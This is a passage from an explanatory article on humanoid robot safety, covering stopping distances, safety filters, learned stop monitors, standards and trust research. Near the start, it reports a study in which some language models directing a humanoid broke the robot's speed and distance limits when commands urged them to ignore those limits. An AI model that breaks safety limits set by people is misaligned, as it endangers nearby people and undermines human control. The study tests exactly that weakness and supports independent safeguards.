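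Timing is a weakness of this kind of judgement. In the ASIMOV video test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers about a metre in that time. Models have improved since, but a large model still takes longer to produce each decision than the software that controls the joints. In GR00T N1, an example given by Nguyen and colleagues, the language and vision module runs 10 times a second, while the module that generates movements runs 120 times.

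A language model may also not always follow a simple rule. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave four small or older models five rules for directing a humanoid. One rule limited the robot to 30 per cent of full speed when a person was within 1 m, and another required it to stop when the person was within 0.5 m. Each session had 100 commands, some of which urged the robot to ignore the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, but GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session.

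Bajrami and colleagues also shortened the conversation history that the models received. This reduced other behavioural problems, but GPT-4o-mini's average number of safety violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. The sessions used text and invented sensor readings, so they don't give an accident rate for a real robot. They are still a good reason to enforce a distance limit with separate, simpler software, which can compare a measured distance with 0.5 m without processing language.

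Such software can enforce only the limits it is given. Tsai and colleagues describe CORE, a system that uses camera images to work out which areas a robot should avoid and then keeps it out of them. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing a boundary, and the robot never crossed a correct boundary. Reliable enforcement therefore wouldn't protect the pitcher if the model had overlooked the lamp's cord.

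### Learning safe contact with the body

Most of these methods try to prevent unexpected contact. In a care home, though, some contact is part of the job, and people may be safer if they can feel what a robot is about to do. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) explored this in a series of three-day workshops with professional dancers, some of whom had disabilities. The dancers danced with two robot arms, linked so that one copied the other's movements, and learned where to hold the arms, how the arms moved and when to duck. Benford and colleagues call this "somatic safety", meaning safety learned through the body as well as by reasoning.

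One of the robot's safety features made this harder. When a dancer moved the robot's arm too fast or too far, the arm suddenly locked. The dancers tried wiggling it to find the limit, as they might with a human partner, but it froze without warning, so they had to move slowly and carefully. Benford and colleagues suggest that a robot should resist increasingly as it nears a limit, so that people can feel the limit coming. Kastritsi and colleagues' posture system already gives this kind of feedback through a simulated spring.

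The dancers' reactions also gave early warning of a fault. During one test, the team played back the wrong recording, and an arm swung towards a dancer who was leaning back on cushions. The dancer drew in her arms and glanced at an operator, and the person at the computer made a worried noise and stood up, about nine seconds before the operator pressed the emergency stop. A robot that recognised such reactions could have slowed down sooner. The cushions, which the team had added for safety, may have made it harder for her to escape.

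This was an artistic study with a few highly skilled people and someone ready to press the stop button, so it can't show that somatic training prevents injuries. Frail residents also shouldn't have to learn a robot's limits by being bumped. Gradual resistance could still help them, because people need no training to feel an arm becoming harder to push. But the arm must also release anyone who is trapped.

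People who can't learn a robot's habits can still tell it when they are uncomfortable. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in virtual reality with a robot moving near people. Feedback that people gave whenever they chose matched how safe they felt more closely than feedback the system requested. The paper also reviewed 20 earlier studies and found that the larger ones had not recruited participants representative of the intended users, so it is unclear how well such methods would work for residents with dementia or limited speech. A robot could keep further away from a resident who objects, but it shouldn't treat her silence as permission to come closer than its stopping distance allows.

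## Can a robot be guaranteed safe at every moment?

A good average can hide rare but dangerous mistakes in what a robot does, as well as in what it predicts. The 99 per cent reliable robot that Rachman and colleagues describe still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a demonstration in which Digit, a real humanoid, moved 66 plastic bins an hour with a success rate between 98 and 100 per cent. At the lower figure, it would fail more than once an hour. A warehouse can tolerate a dropped bin, but the robot has to stop every time someone steps in front of it.

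Daniele Pucci, the chief executive of Generative Bionics, distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case" in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). His company combines AI with independent safety-critical controls. If the two really are independent, the AI can make mistakes as long as something simpler reliably stops the robot before it hurts anyone.

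### How rare is rare enough?

The performance levels in ISO 13849 set numerical limits on how often that simpler part may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure is a fault that leaves the part unable to protect anyone, such as a switch that sticks and no longer cuts the power.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | Average time between failures at that limit | Failures at that limit in 1,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year |
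|---|---|---|---|
| c | 3 in a million | 38 years of continuous running | 6 a year |
| d | 1 in a million | 114 years | 2 a year |
| e | 1 in ten million | 1,142 years | 1 every five years |

Even if only one in 10,000 of the robot's mistakes were dangerous, it would make a dangerous one every 100 days, about 400 times as often as level d allows. No plausible improvement in the AI's average performance would close that gap soon, so engineers add a separate safety function. The failures in the table are less alarming than they look, because a failed safety function hurts nobody unless someone needs it before the fault is found.

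Testing alone can hardly prove such low rates. If failures occur at random with a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a robot with that rate would get through it only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ

For a dangerous failure rate of one in a million hours, the required test time T is about three million hours. Running day and night, one robot would need 342 years to reach that total, and a thousand robots would need about four months. A single dangerous failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. A software update that affected the safety function would, strictly speaking, restart the count.

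Agility Robotics has logged more than 65,000 hours with its humanoids, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if no dangerous failures occurred in those hours, we could conclude only that the rate of such failures is below about one in 22,000 hours, which is 46 times the limit for level d. Earlier versions of its Digit robot had to work behind barriers, so their record is little evidence of how safe a robot is with people around it.

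Engineers usually avoid this problem by calculating the rate from the parts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Siemens emergency stop. One part detects the button press, a safety computer decides what to do, and two heavy-duty switches cut the power. Their dangerous-failure rates are about 0.9, 5.0 and 1.5 per billion hours, and the total of 7.4 is well within level e.

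The two switches are in series, so either can cut the power, and the system keeps checking that neither has stuck. But a single cause, such as overheating, can disable both. If 10 per cent of failures disable both switches, as a cautious calculation assumes, adding the second switch makes dangerous failures at most about ten times rarer.

The method depends on knowing how parts wear out. Manufacturers can measure this for a switch by running many identical ones until they break, but nobody has comparable figures for the software that keeps a humanoid upright. Ding and colleagues at Siemens could account for everything in their own safety system up to the point where the stop command reached the robot.

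### Keeping a safe distance

The most direct worst-case protection is to keep people far enough away. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap between person and robot that still lets the robot stop before contact. ISO's guidance for cobots adds it up as follows:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past a sensor before the sensor registers it. Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

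Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that safety standards assume, while the robot approaches her at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then slows at a steady rate, and C and Z add up to 0.3 m. The table compares a robot that brakes to a halt in 0.4 seconds with a humanoid that needs 1.5 seconds to kneel under control. Both times are illustrative.

| Term | 0.4 s stop | 1.5 s controlled kneel |
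|---|---|---|
| S_h, person's movement | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 m |
| S_r, robot's movement before braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s, robot's movement while stopping | ½ × 1 × 0.4 = 0.20 m | ½ × 1 × 1.5 = 0.75 m |
| C + Z, allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| S, total | 1.40 m | 3.71 m |

Most of the difference comes from the person, who walks 1.76 m further during the kneel. Slowing the humanoid down therefore helps less than one might expect. At 0.5 m/s, it would still need about 3.3 m if kneeling took just as long. The braking robot would stop in half the time at half the speed and need only 0.9 m.

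A clear zone of 3.7 m in every direction covers about 43 square metres, compared with 6 for the braking robot. In a corridor 2.4 m wide, a humanoid that kept this distance could never walk past anyone. Using a model of human movement that predicts the person will turn aside could shorten the distance, but the guarantee would then depend on that prediction being correct.

Ding and colleagues measured how quickly a real humanoid stops. They had a Unitree G1 carry small cubes around a 3 by 1.5 m cell with a light curtain (a row of light beams that detects anyone who breaks it) across the open side. The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds after the stop command to reach a balanced standstill. It takes longer when the command arrives mid-step, because it first has to put its foot down where it can bring itself to a halt. Braking too sharply can also tip it over. A designer has to use the slowest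 stop in the calculation, because a person could walk in at any moment.

They put the worst-case time from broken beam to standstill at about 1.1 seconds, which appears to assume the usual wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. With the longest delay the system tolerates, 192 milliseconds, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers another 25 cm in the extra time. The slowest stop in their tests of a lost connection also took 1.3 seconds. The robot stayed upright in all 12 of those tests, which is encouraging, but so few tests can't rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate as high as 22 per cent.

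Distance also can't protect people when the job involves contact. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told an industry conference that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding things, whereas humanoids are useful because they touch things (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wise distinguishes "cooperative" safety, where people and robots share a space, from "collaborative" safety, where they handle the same object. Separation distances can provide cooperative safety. But when a person and ergoCub hold the same box, the task leaves no distance between them, so protection has to come from limiting contact force and keeping the robot on its feet.

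### Checking every command

A robot that halts whenever someone crosses a line will halt often. A safety filter is more flexible: it is software that checks each command and changes it as little as needed to keep the robot within safe limits. Its designers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive whenever the robot's situation x is safe. For a person nearby, h might be the gap between her and the robot minus the smallest gap they permit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

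dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and α sets how late the filter intervenes. The condition lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller. At worst the margin decays as e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

If the margin is 0.5 m and α is 2 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 1 m/s. If the person is standing still and the robot's main software commands an approach at 0.8 m/s, the filter does not change the command. Once the margin falls to 0.3 m, the limit is 0.6 m/s, and the filter reduces the robot's speed to that limit.

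A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s is a harder case. With a margin of 0.5 m, even standing still would break the condition, so the filter has to make the robot retreat at 0.6 m/s. At 0.25 m, the required speed rises to 1.1 m/s. If the robot can't walk backwards faster than 1 m/s, the guarantee fails once the margin falls below 0.3 m. If the person keeps walking, she uses up the remaining margin half a second later. A wall or another person behind the robot would make the guarantee fail sooner.

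This simple version also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A better h subtracts the braking distance. For the arm in the earlier example, which needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s, a margin of 0.5 m shrinks to 0.25 m. *Can I join you?* (2026), a paper on humanoids that rearrange themselves to join a group, uses a filter that controls acceleration for this reason. The filter adjusts the autonomous robots but can't control one that an operator steers, just as no filter can control people. Because the operator's robot may move in ways the calculation doesn't allow for, the paper calls its filter "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee of collision-free behavior".

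The robot may not respond to commands exactly as its model predicts. If it drifts towards someone 0.1 m/s faster than predicted and α is 2, the margin can fall as much as 5 cm below zero (0.1 divided by 2). Designers who know the size of the error can set the limit 5 cm further out. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) designs a filter to account for this kind of mismatch in TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints. Experiments on the real robot included balancing on one leg, keeping both hands inside a boundary during tai chi movements, and avoiding an obstacle while an operator controlled it.

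Other filters have run on real humanoids, but several depend on information a robot in a hospital wouldn't have. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares them. One system filters an operator's live commands to a G1, using obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset instead of the robot's own sensors. Another, ConstrainedMimic, keeps a G1 within limits while the robot imitates recorded movements, but requires the shape of the surroundings in advance.

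The electrical-switching system uses a depth camera on the robot itself. The operator selects the object that the robot is meant to touch, and the filter protects everything else. This partly answers Wise's objection that a robot can't do useful work if it has to avoid all contact. A switch is easier to exempt than a person, though, because a care robot may need to touch a resident's arm while avoiding her face, and both move.

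### Overriding a learned controller

This kind of filter checks only the next instant. Reachability analysis calculates every situation that could follow from the present one, given limits on how the person and robot can move. If none of those situations is dangerous, the robot is safe whatever either does within those limits. Someone who walks at up to 1.6 m/s will be within 2.56 m of her starting point after 1.6 seconds. This distance equals S_h in the kneeling example, so the separation distance is a reachability calculation along a straight line.

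Engineers can also work backwards to find the situations a robot can't escape. A cart whose braking distance is longer than the gap ahead, for example, is certain to hit something. The calculation is manageable for a cart because only a few numbers are needed to describe it. The G1's 29 joints each have an angle and a speed, which makes 58 numbers before counting the tilt and motion of its body. With just ten possible values for each, there would be 10⁵⁸ combinations to check.

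Where engineers can do the calculation, they can have a simple controller override a learned one. The learned controller does the work while a monitor keeps checking whether a backup could still bring the robot to a safe stop. The backup takes over just before that would become impossible. The guarantee then depends on the backup and the monitor, so it holds however clever or unpredictable the learned controller is. Digit has a version of this override. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a dedicated safety computer on the robot that intervenes if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

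A cart's backup can be a brake, but a humanoid's has to keep the robot balanced, which makes it nearly as complicated as the controller it replaces. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied a backup that brings a G1 to a stable stance with both feet on the ground and its arms raised beside its body. They ran the backup in simulation from many moments of a task and recorded whether the robot reached the stance without falling or hitting anything. They then trained a neural network to estimate the probability of success and trigger the stop before that probability fell below a chosen threshold.

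A robot can stop easily at most moments during ordinary work, and a network trained mainly on those moments would learn little about the dangerous ones. Sun and colleagues therefore kept returning to the borderline cases that the network got wrong. They then ran the monitor on a real G1. They limited the study to a known task in a known environment, so a new job would need new simulations.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, wanted a monitor that would work whatever the robot was doing. They trained one network to predict whether a stop would succeed, and another to score danger in the spirit of reachability analysis:

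V(now) = max(g, min(l, V(next)))

Here g is positive when the robot is too low or tilted too far, and l is positive while it is still moving. If the robot comes to rest upright, l drops to zero or below and V stays low. If it tips over first, g becomes positive, and the formula raises V for the earlier moments that led to the fall. The robot attempts to stop only if both networks have predicted that a stop is feasible at each of the last few checks. Otherwise it lets itself fall, using its motors only to resist the movement.

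In simulation, the G1 stopped successfully from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting points taken from recordings of human movement. Of the stops the system approved, 99.78 per cent succeeded. In another simulated test, Long and colleagues triggered stops near the riskiest moment of 59 movements, including walking, dancing and fighting. The robot failed in all 30 trials to which the monitor gave the highest danger scores, and in 9 of 510 trials with lower scores. They then tried five of the movements on a real G1.

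These are strong results for a learned system, but they are averages. About one approved stop in 450 ended in a fall. At that rate, a robot that made one emergency stop per eight-hour shift would fall about once every 3,600 hours, nearly 300 times as often as level d allows. Ordinary walking should be easier than many of the test movements, so the real rate might be much lower, but nobody has shown that it is a thousand times lower.

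The monitor makes both kinds of mistake. It approved 3.89 per cent of the stops that were going to fail. If all these figures describe the same starting points, the system must also have refused about a third of the stops that would have succeeded. An unnecessary fall may be worse than a clumsy stop for someone standing next to the robot, and neither network accounts for where people are.

### Why the off switch isn't enough

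Machinery engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power at once. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In category 2, it stops but keeps its power. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine without power can't start moving again on a faulty command.

Cutting the power makes a fixed arm safe, but it makes a humanoid that needs power to balance fall over. Ding and colleagues call this difference the "fail-passive gap". In their Siemens example, the two switches that cut the power could reach the highest performance level. The humanoid has to replace those switches with a wireless message and balancing software that has no known failure rate.

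Agility ran into this problem with its third-generation Digit robot, which at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if it lost communication with the controller. They moved the safety computer on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which lets it come to a controlled halt before the power goes off. Digit can also stop this way if it loses contact.

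A humanoid that stops by standing still never completes a category 1 stop, which ends with the power cut, because it needs power to stay balanced. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their G1's balanced standstill to category 1, but it is closer to category 2, in which the power stays on. The robot also depends on its sensors, motors and software for as long as it stands there, so a fault ten minutes later could make it fall on a technician who has come to see why it stopped.

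Locking the joints doesn't solve this. A rigid humanoid can stay standing if its weight is over its feet, but the one in the earlier example tips over at about 9 degrees, and a person who stumbles against it could push it that far. A robot with a wide wheeled base or four legs can brake or lie down, but a two-legged robot has to lower itself to a posture it can hold without balancing.

### Dropping to its knees

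Agility's Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, uses cameras and an onboard computer to look for people. Depending on what it detects, it can move out of the way, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

Kneeling brings the robot's weight closer to the floor, so it would fall with less energy, and gives it a broader base than two feet. If the robot can hold the position with its motors off, it has reached a safe state and can complete a category 1 stop. Someone who sees the robot kneel can also easily tell that it has detected her, which she could not tell from a face. The headline about fear shows that people may also read an emotion into the movement.

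Kneeling can take too long. If a person comes round a corner 2 m away at 1.6 m/s, she reaches the robot in 1.25 seconds. A robot that needed 1.5 seconds to kneel would still be kneeling down when she reached it, even if it had been standing still when she appeared. A walking robot could stop first and then kneel, which would prevent a collision sooner, but it could still fall on her before it finished kneeling. By the earlier formula, a humanoid walking at 1 m/s that took a second to stop would need to see her from about 2.7 m away. It should therefore slow down before blind corners or get a warning from a sensor on the wall.

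A kneeling robot can also trap someone's foot, and it can't kneel safely on a staircase. Digit 5 can carry 50 pounds (23 kg), and holding a load out in front makes it harder for the robot to lower its body. A robot that knelt every time someone passed would do little work in a busy corridor. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids, including the new Digit, remain less predictable near people than similar machines on wheels.

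To judge the response, a buyer would need to know the longest time the robot takes to kneel from any point in its stride with its heaviest load, and how hard a push it can withstand once it is down. A video of one successful kneel can't provide either figure. Koetsier (2026) argues more generally in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that polished demonstrations show ideal conditions, while a robot's safety depends on how it handles rare and messy situations.

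### What the guarantees assume

Separation distances, filters and override controllers can all come with a mathematical proof that the robot will not hit anyone if certain conditions hold. Most of these conditions concern the world outside the calculation.

| What the guarantee assumes | How it can fail | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect everyone who is close enough to matter | A resident is crouching behind a linen cart | The robot doesn't begin to stop |
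| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | A child runs at 3 m/s | The kneeling robot needs about 6 m instead of 3.7 m |
| The floor has enough grip | Someone has just mopped it | The robot slides or falls while braking |
| Commands take effect on time | An overloaded computer adds 0.1 s | Person and robot come 26 cm closer before braking begins |
| Motors, brakes and power supply work | A battery connector comes loose | The main controller and its backup fail together |

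To stop from 1 m/s in 0.4 seconds, a robot has to slow down at 2.5 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.25 between the robot and the floor. Dry flooring usually provides more than that, but a wet or greasy floor may not. A wheeled robot that slides needs more room to stop, while a walking robot that slips may lose its balance and be unable to make a controlled stop.

Designers choose how fast to assume people move. If they assumed that anyone might run at 3 m/s, the robot would have to stay so far from people that it would be useless in most rooms. The 1.6 m/s figure is a compromise suited to adults at work. People can move faster than that, and the figure doesn't cover someone who falls towards the robot or throws out an arm.

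Sensing is probably the weakest condition, because robots increasingly use learned software to recognise people. Suppose a detector misses a person in 1 per cent of camera images. Its misses tend to come in succession, because whatever hid her in one image, such as a cart or glare from sunlight, is usually still there in the next. The chance of missing her in three images running is therefore higher than the one in a million it would be if each miss were independent. Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than adding images, as long as the same obstacle doesn't block both sensors. Pucci's distinction applies here too, since even a system with a perfect proof is only good on average if its detector is.

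Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, whom Koetsier quotes, argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something earlier in its decision-making has gone wrong. Cass wants developers to learn continuously from failures, which iMerit has a commercial interest in helping them do. That would make emergencies rarer, but robots would still need a last line of defence because some mistakes will always be new.

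Agility plans to measure how often its detection software fails and to keep monitoring it after deployment, in case conditions change. The company is also starting in factories and warehouses because it can check its assumptions about the people and spaces there. A manager can keep the floor dry, put sensors at blind corners and train everyone who enters. Few of those measures would last in a family home, where Agility expects to need far more advanced technology and evidence of safety.

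## Do people trust humanlike robots more and work better with them?

Even a robot that always stops in time is no help if people refuse to use it. An armed robot called SWORD was sent to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because technical faults had made it move unexpectedly and they didn't trust it. Another unit named its bomb-disposal robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes both cases. Neither robot was a humanoid, and the soldiers judged each by how it had performed.

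Designers of humanlike robots hope that people will trust a robot before it has a track record. Researchers have tested many times whether humanlike design earns this trust by comparing people's reactions to more and less humanlike robots.

### The average effect

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, so a d of 0.5 means that people with the humanlike robot scored half a standard deviation higher on average.

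The most direct evidence comes from a 2021 meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, who screened more than 4,800 articles and combined 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. The humanlike features included a robot's appearance, movement and communication, and how researchers described it to people.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | Chance that a person with the humanlike robot scores higher than a person with the other robot | Does the confidence interval include zero? |
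|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.50 | 64% | No |
| Trust | 0.73 | 70% | No |
| Perceived safety | 0.17 | 55% | Yes |
| Task performance | 0.26 | 57% | Yes |

The percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve, and 50 per cent would mean no difference. A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. When it includes zero, the humanlike features may have had no effect, although a small benefit is also possible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.26 on task performance, a researcher would need about 230 people in each of two groups, which few robotics laboratories can recruit.

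People therefore reported more trust in humanlike robots, but there is no good evidence that they felt safer or worked better with them. A factory worker who trusts a humanoid more without getting more done gains little and may become less careful.

*Friend or Tool?* (2021), TU Berlin's announcement of the results, says that many people consider humanlike design essential for trust and acceptance, but that the analysis found a lack of evidence for this. That is compatible with a d of 0.73 for trust, because humanlike features can raise trust on average in the experiments researchers have run without being necessary for trust, or even useful, in a particular job.

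### Where human-likeness helps

The effects varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one robot. If, for illustration, the true effect averaged 0.50 across uses with a standard deviation of 0.50, humanlike features would do harm in about one use in six.

Much of the variation depends on what the robot is for. Humanlike features helped consistently in social settings such as care and education, but results were mixed in service and industrial work. One likely reason is that a companion robot's job includes being pleasant to talk to, so making it more likeable also makes it better at its job, whereas a face doesn't help a robot arm hold a part for a worker.

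People also changed their behaviour only when a humanlike feature was relevant to the task. TU Berlin gives the example of an eye movement that signals what the robot is processing, which a worker can act on, for instance by reaching for a different part. A fixed smile may make her rate the robot as friendlier, but it gives her no information she can use. This fits the earlier experiment with Pepper, in which deeper eye sockets helped people because they showed what the camera could see.

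The distinction matters for humanoids because they often combine useful and decorative features. A head that turns towards whatever the robot is about to pick up could improve teamwork, but that wouldn't mean the robot also needs a nose, a name or legs.

### Appearance or performance?

Hancock and colleagues compared how a robot's performance and attributes affect trust. Performance included reliability and false alarm rate, while attributes covered human-likeness, personality and how close the robot was to the person. In experiments, performance had a larger effect (d = 0.71) than attributes (d = 0.47). This ranking is uncertain, because the performance figure comes from only two studies and the attributes figure from eight.

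The correlational studies showed a clearer gap. Trust had a correlation of 0.34 with performance but only 0.03 with attributes, based on five studies each. Squaring these correlations shows that performance could account for about 12 per cent of the variation in trust, and attributes for about 0.1 per cent. A correlation can't show that performance caused the trust, but these results give little support to the idea that appearance matters as much.

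Hancock's figure for the effect of performance on trust, 0.71, is almost the same as Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch's 0.73 for human-likeness, but this doesn't show that the two matter equally. The size of d depends on how different the robots in an experiment are. Comparing a perfect robot with one that fails half the time should produce a bigger effect than comparing robots with failure rates of 1 and 2 per cent. To weigh appearance against reliability, an experiment would have to vary both by amounts a buyer might really have to choose between.

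A later meta-analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, updates this work and identifies more influences on trust. It uses the same broad groups of factors: the person, the robot and the context. The robot's performance and attributes both remain important, so appearance has some effect on trust, though it can't make up for poor performance.

Research on children weakly suggests that human-likeness can reduce trust. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) analysed 20 studies and separated social trust, such as telling a robot a secret, from trust in competence, such as accepting a robot's name for an unfamiliar object. When both kinds were analysed together, more humanlike robots earned less trust in their competence (d = −0.26). In an analysis of trust in competence alone, the effect was in the opposite direction (d = 0.17), and the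 interval included zero.

Because the result changes sign with the method of analysis, it is not a sound basis for design. The individual studies were also small, with only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the average size. Stower and colleagues also defined "humanlike" unusually broadly. They counted a robot that made mistakes as more humanlike than one that didn't, and where a study compared a robot with a human interviewer, they counted the human as the humanlike option. One possible explanation for the negative result is that children expect more of a humanlike robot than it can do.

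### Faces and names on robot arms

Factory experiments bear more directly on working beside a robot. In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust* (Roesler and Onnasch, 2020), 44 people assembled mock circuit boards from Lego bricks with a one-armed cobot called Sawyer. The robot took boxes of bricks from a rack, appeared to scan the contents, and handed the boxes over. For half the participants, the screen above the arm showed moving eyes, and the instructions introduced the robot as a colleague named Tom. For the others, the screen showed the manufacturer's logo, and the instructions described the robot as a tool. The arm moved the same way for everyone.

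People rated Tom's reliability at 74 per cent on average, compared with 83 per cent for the tool, although the researchers had expected them to trust Tom more. The difference is roughly 0.8 standard deviations, but with so few participants the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4. On a single question about overall trust, people also rated the tool higher, at 80 per cent compared with 72 per cent for Tom, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Roesler and Onnasch report no such difference on a longer trust questionnaire.

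The researchers also timed how long people took to assemble and check each board, assuming that someone who trusted the robot would check its bricks less carefully. The time fell from about 18 seconds at the start to 13 after some practice. The robot's design made no significant difference to this time, although its eyes and name had changed an opinion people held about it.

It isn't clear why Tom seemed less reliable. Roesler suggests in TU Berlin's announcement that humanlike features can disguise that a robot is a tool, which lowers trust in settings where people want a tool. People may also have found the eyes silly. But participants did not rate the robot with eyes and a name as significantly more humanlike than the one with a logo, so human-likeness may not have been the cause. The experiment also changed the face and the description together, so it is impossible to tell which one mattered.

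*Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots* describes a similar comparison in a virtual assembly hall, where 65 people worked with either a mechanical-looking cobot or a humanlike version. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. A study of this size would usually detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, but it would miss a difference of 0.3 about three times out of four. The result is therefore evidence against a large trust advantage for humanlike cobots in this kind of work, but it does not rule out a small one.

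In both experiments, people came to trust the robot more as they worked with it. Overall trust in Sawyer rose from 74 to 80 per cent after eight deliveries without a mistake, and in the virtual assembly hall, trust increased with both versions of the cobot. One argument for humanlike robots is that they feel familiar from the start. For someone who will use the same robot every day, less than an hour of good service may provide much of that familiarity. First impressions matter more for a hospital visitor who meets a robot only once.

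### The uncanny valley

In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, but only up to a point. He thought that liking drops sharply into unease when the resemblance is close but imperfect, and recovers only when the robot is almost indistinguishable from a person. Mori called this drop the uncanny valley.

*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, supports the first part of Mori's curve. Liking rose with human-likeness, then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale. Almost no robot scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human-likeness, so the data can't show whether liking falls beyond that point. The analysis also found no sign that movement makes the effect stronger, contrary to what Mori thought. Human-likeness explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in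 how much different groups liked their robots.

Disliking a robot is also different from not trusting it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust. About half concerned robots, and most of the others concerned animated characters on a screen. Of the 41 studies that tested for a link, 10 found no effect on trust. Among the other 31, 17 reported a direct effect and 24 reported an effect that depended on or worked through another factor, with 10 reporting both. The review accepted each study's interpretation of its own results, so the evidence may be weaker than these counts suggest.

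In one of the stronger studies in the review, Mathur and Reichling showed people pictures of robot faces and asked how much of a virtual $100 they would entrust to each robot. People entrusted less to robots whose faces fell into the uncanny valley. In another study, 255 people rated robot faces. Younger and middle-aged adults trusted the nearly human faces less, but people over 60 trusted faces more the more human they looked. This matters for care robots because the engineers are usually much younger than the people they design for.

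Most humanoids built for work have a blank visor or a simple screen instead of a lifelike face, which should keep them out of Mori's uncanny valley. People can still find them unsettling for other reasons, as recent research on home robots shows.

### Pictures, small robots and questionnaires

Much of this evidence comes from situations unlike working beside a full-sized humanoid. In 42 of the 53 studies that Alipour and colleagues reviewed, people looked at pictures, watched videos or read transcripts rather than interacting with a robot or character in real time. Forty-six relied entirely on what people said about themselves, and none measured trust through people's behaviour during a real interaction. Hancock and colleagues likewise found that researchers almost always measured trust only once, with a questionnaire after the interaction.

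The trust people report can differ from how they act. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people received advice from a computer, a virtual character or a human. People tended to report more trust when the adviser looked more human, but whether they followed the advice depended on how good the advice was. If the same applies to robots, some of the trust found in the meta-analyses would disappear when people had to make a real decision.

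The robots in these studies are often small. About a third of the ratings in the uncanny valley meta-analysis are of NAO, and most of the studies with children also used humanoid robots, most often NAO. NAO is about 58 cm tall and weighs about 5.5 kg. By the earlier rod calculation, a falling NAO would release about 16 J, compared with 420 J for the full-sized robot in that example. People have good reason to feel relaxed next to a robot they could pick up with one hand, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would feel if a much larger one walked up behind them.

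### Would people want a full-sized humanoid at home?

*Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (Radka, Layne and Cakmak, 2025) reports two online studies of robots like those that companies now sell for homes. In the studies, run at the University of Washington, 76 people looked at AI-generated pictures of robots helping older adults with eight tasks. Each task had a picture of the same humanoid and a picture of a machine built for that job, such as a stairlift or a robot vacuum cleaner. The table shows which robot the 40 people in the first study would prefer in their home.

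| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose robot | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Managing medicines | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
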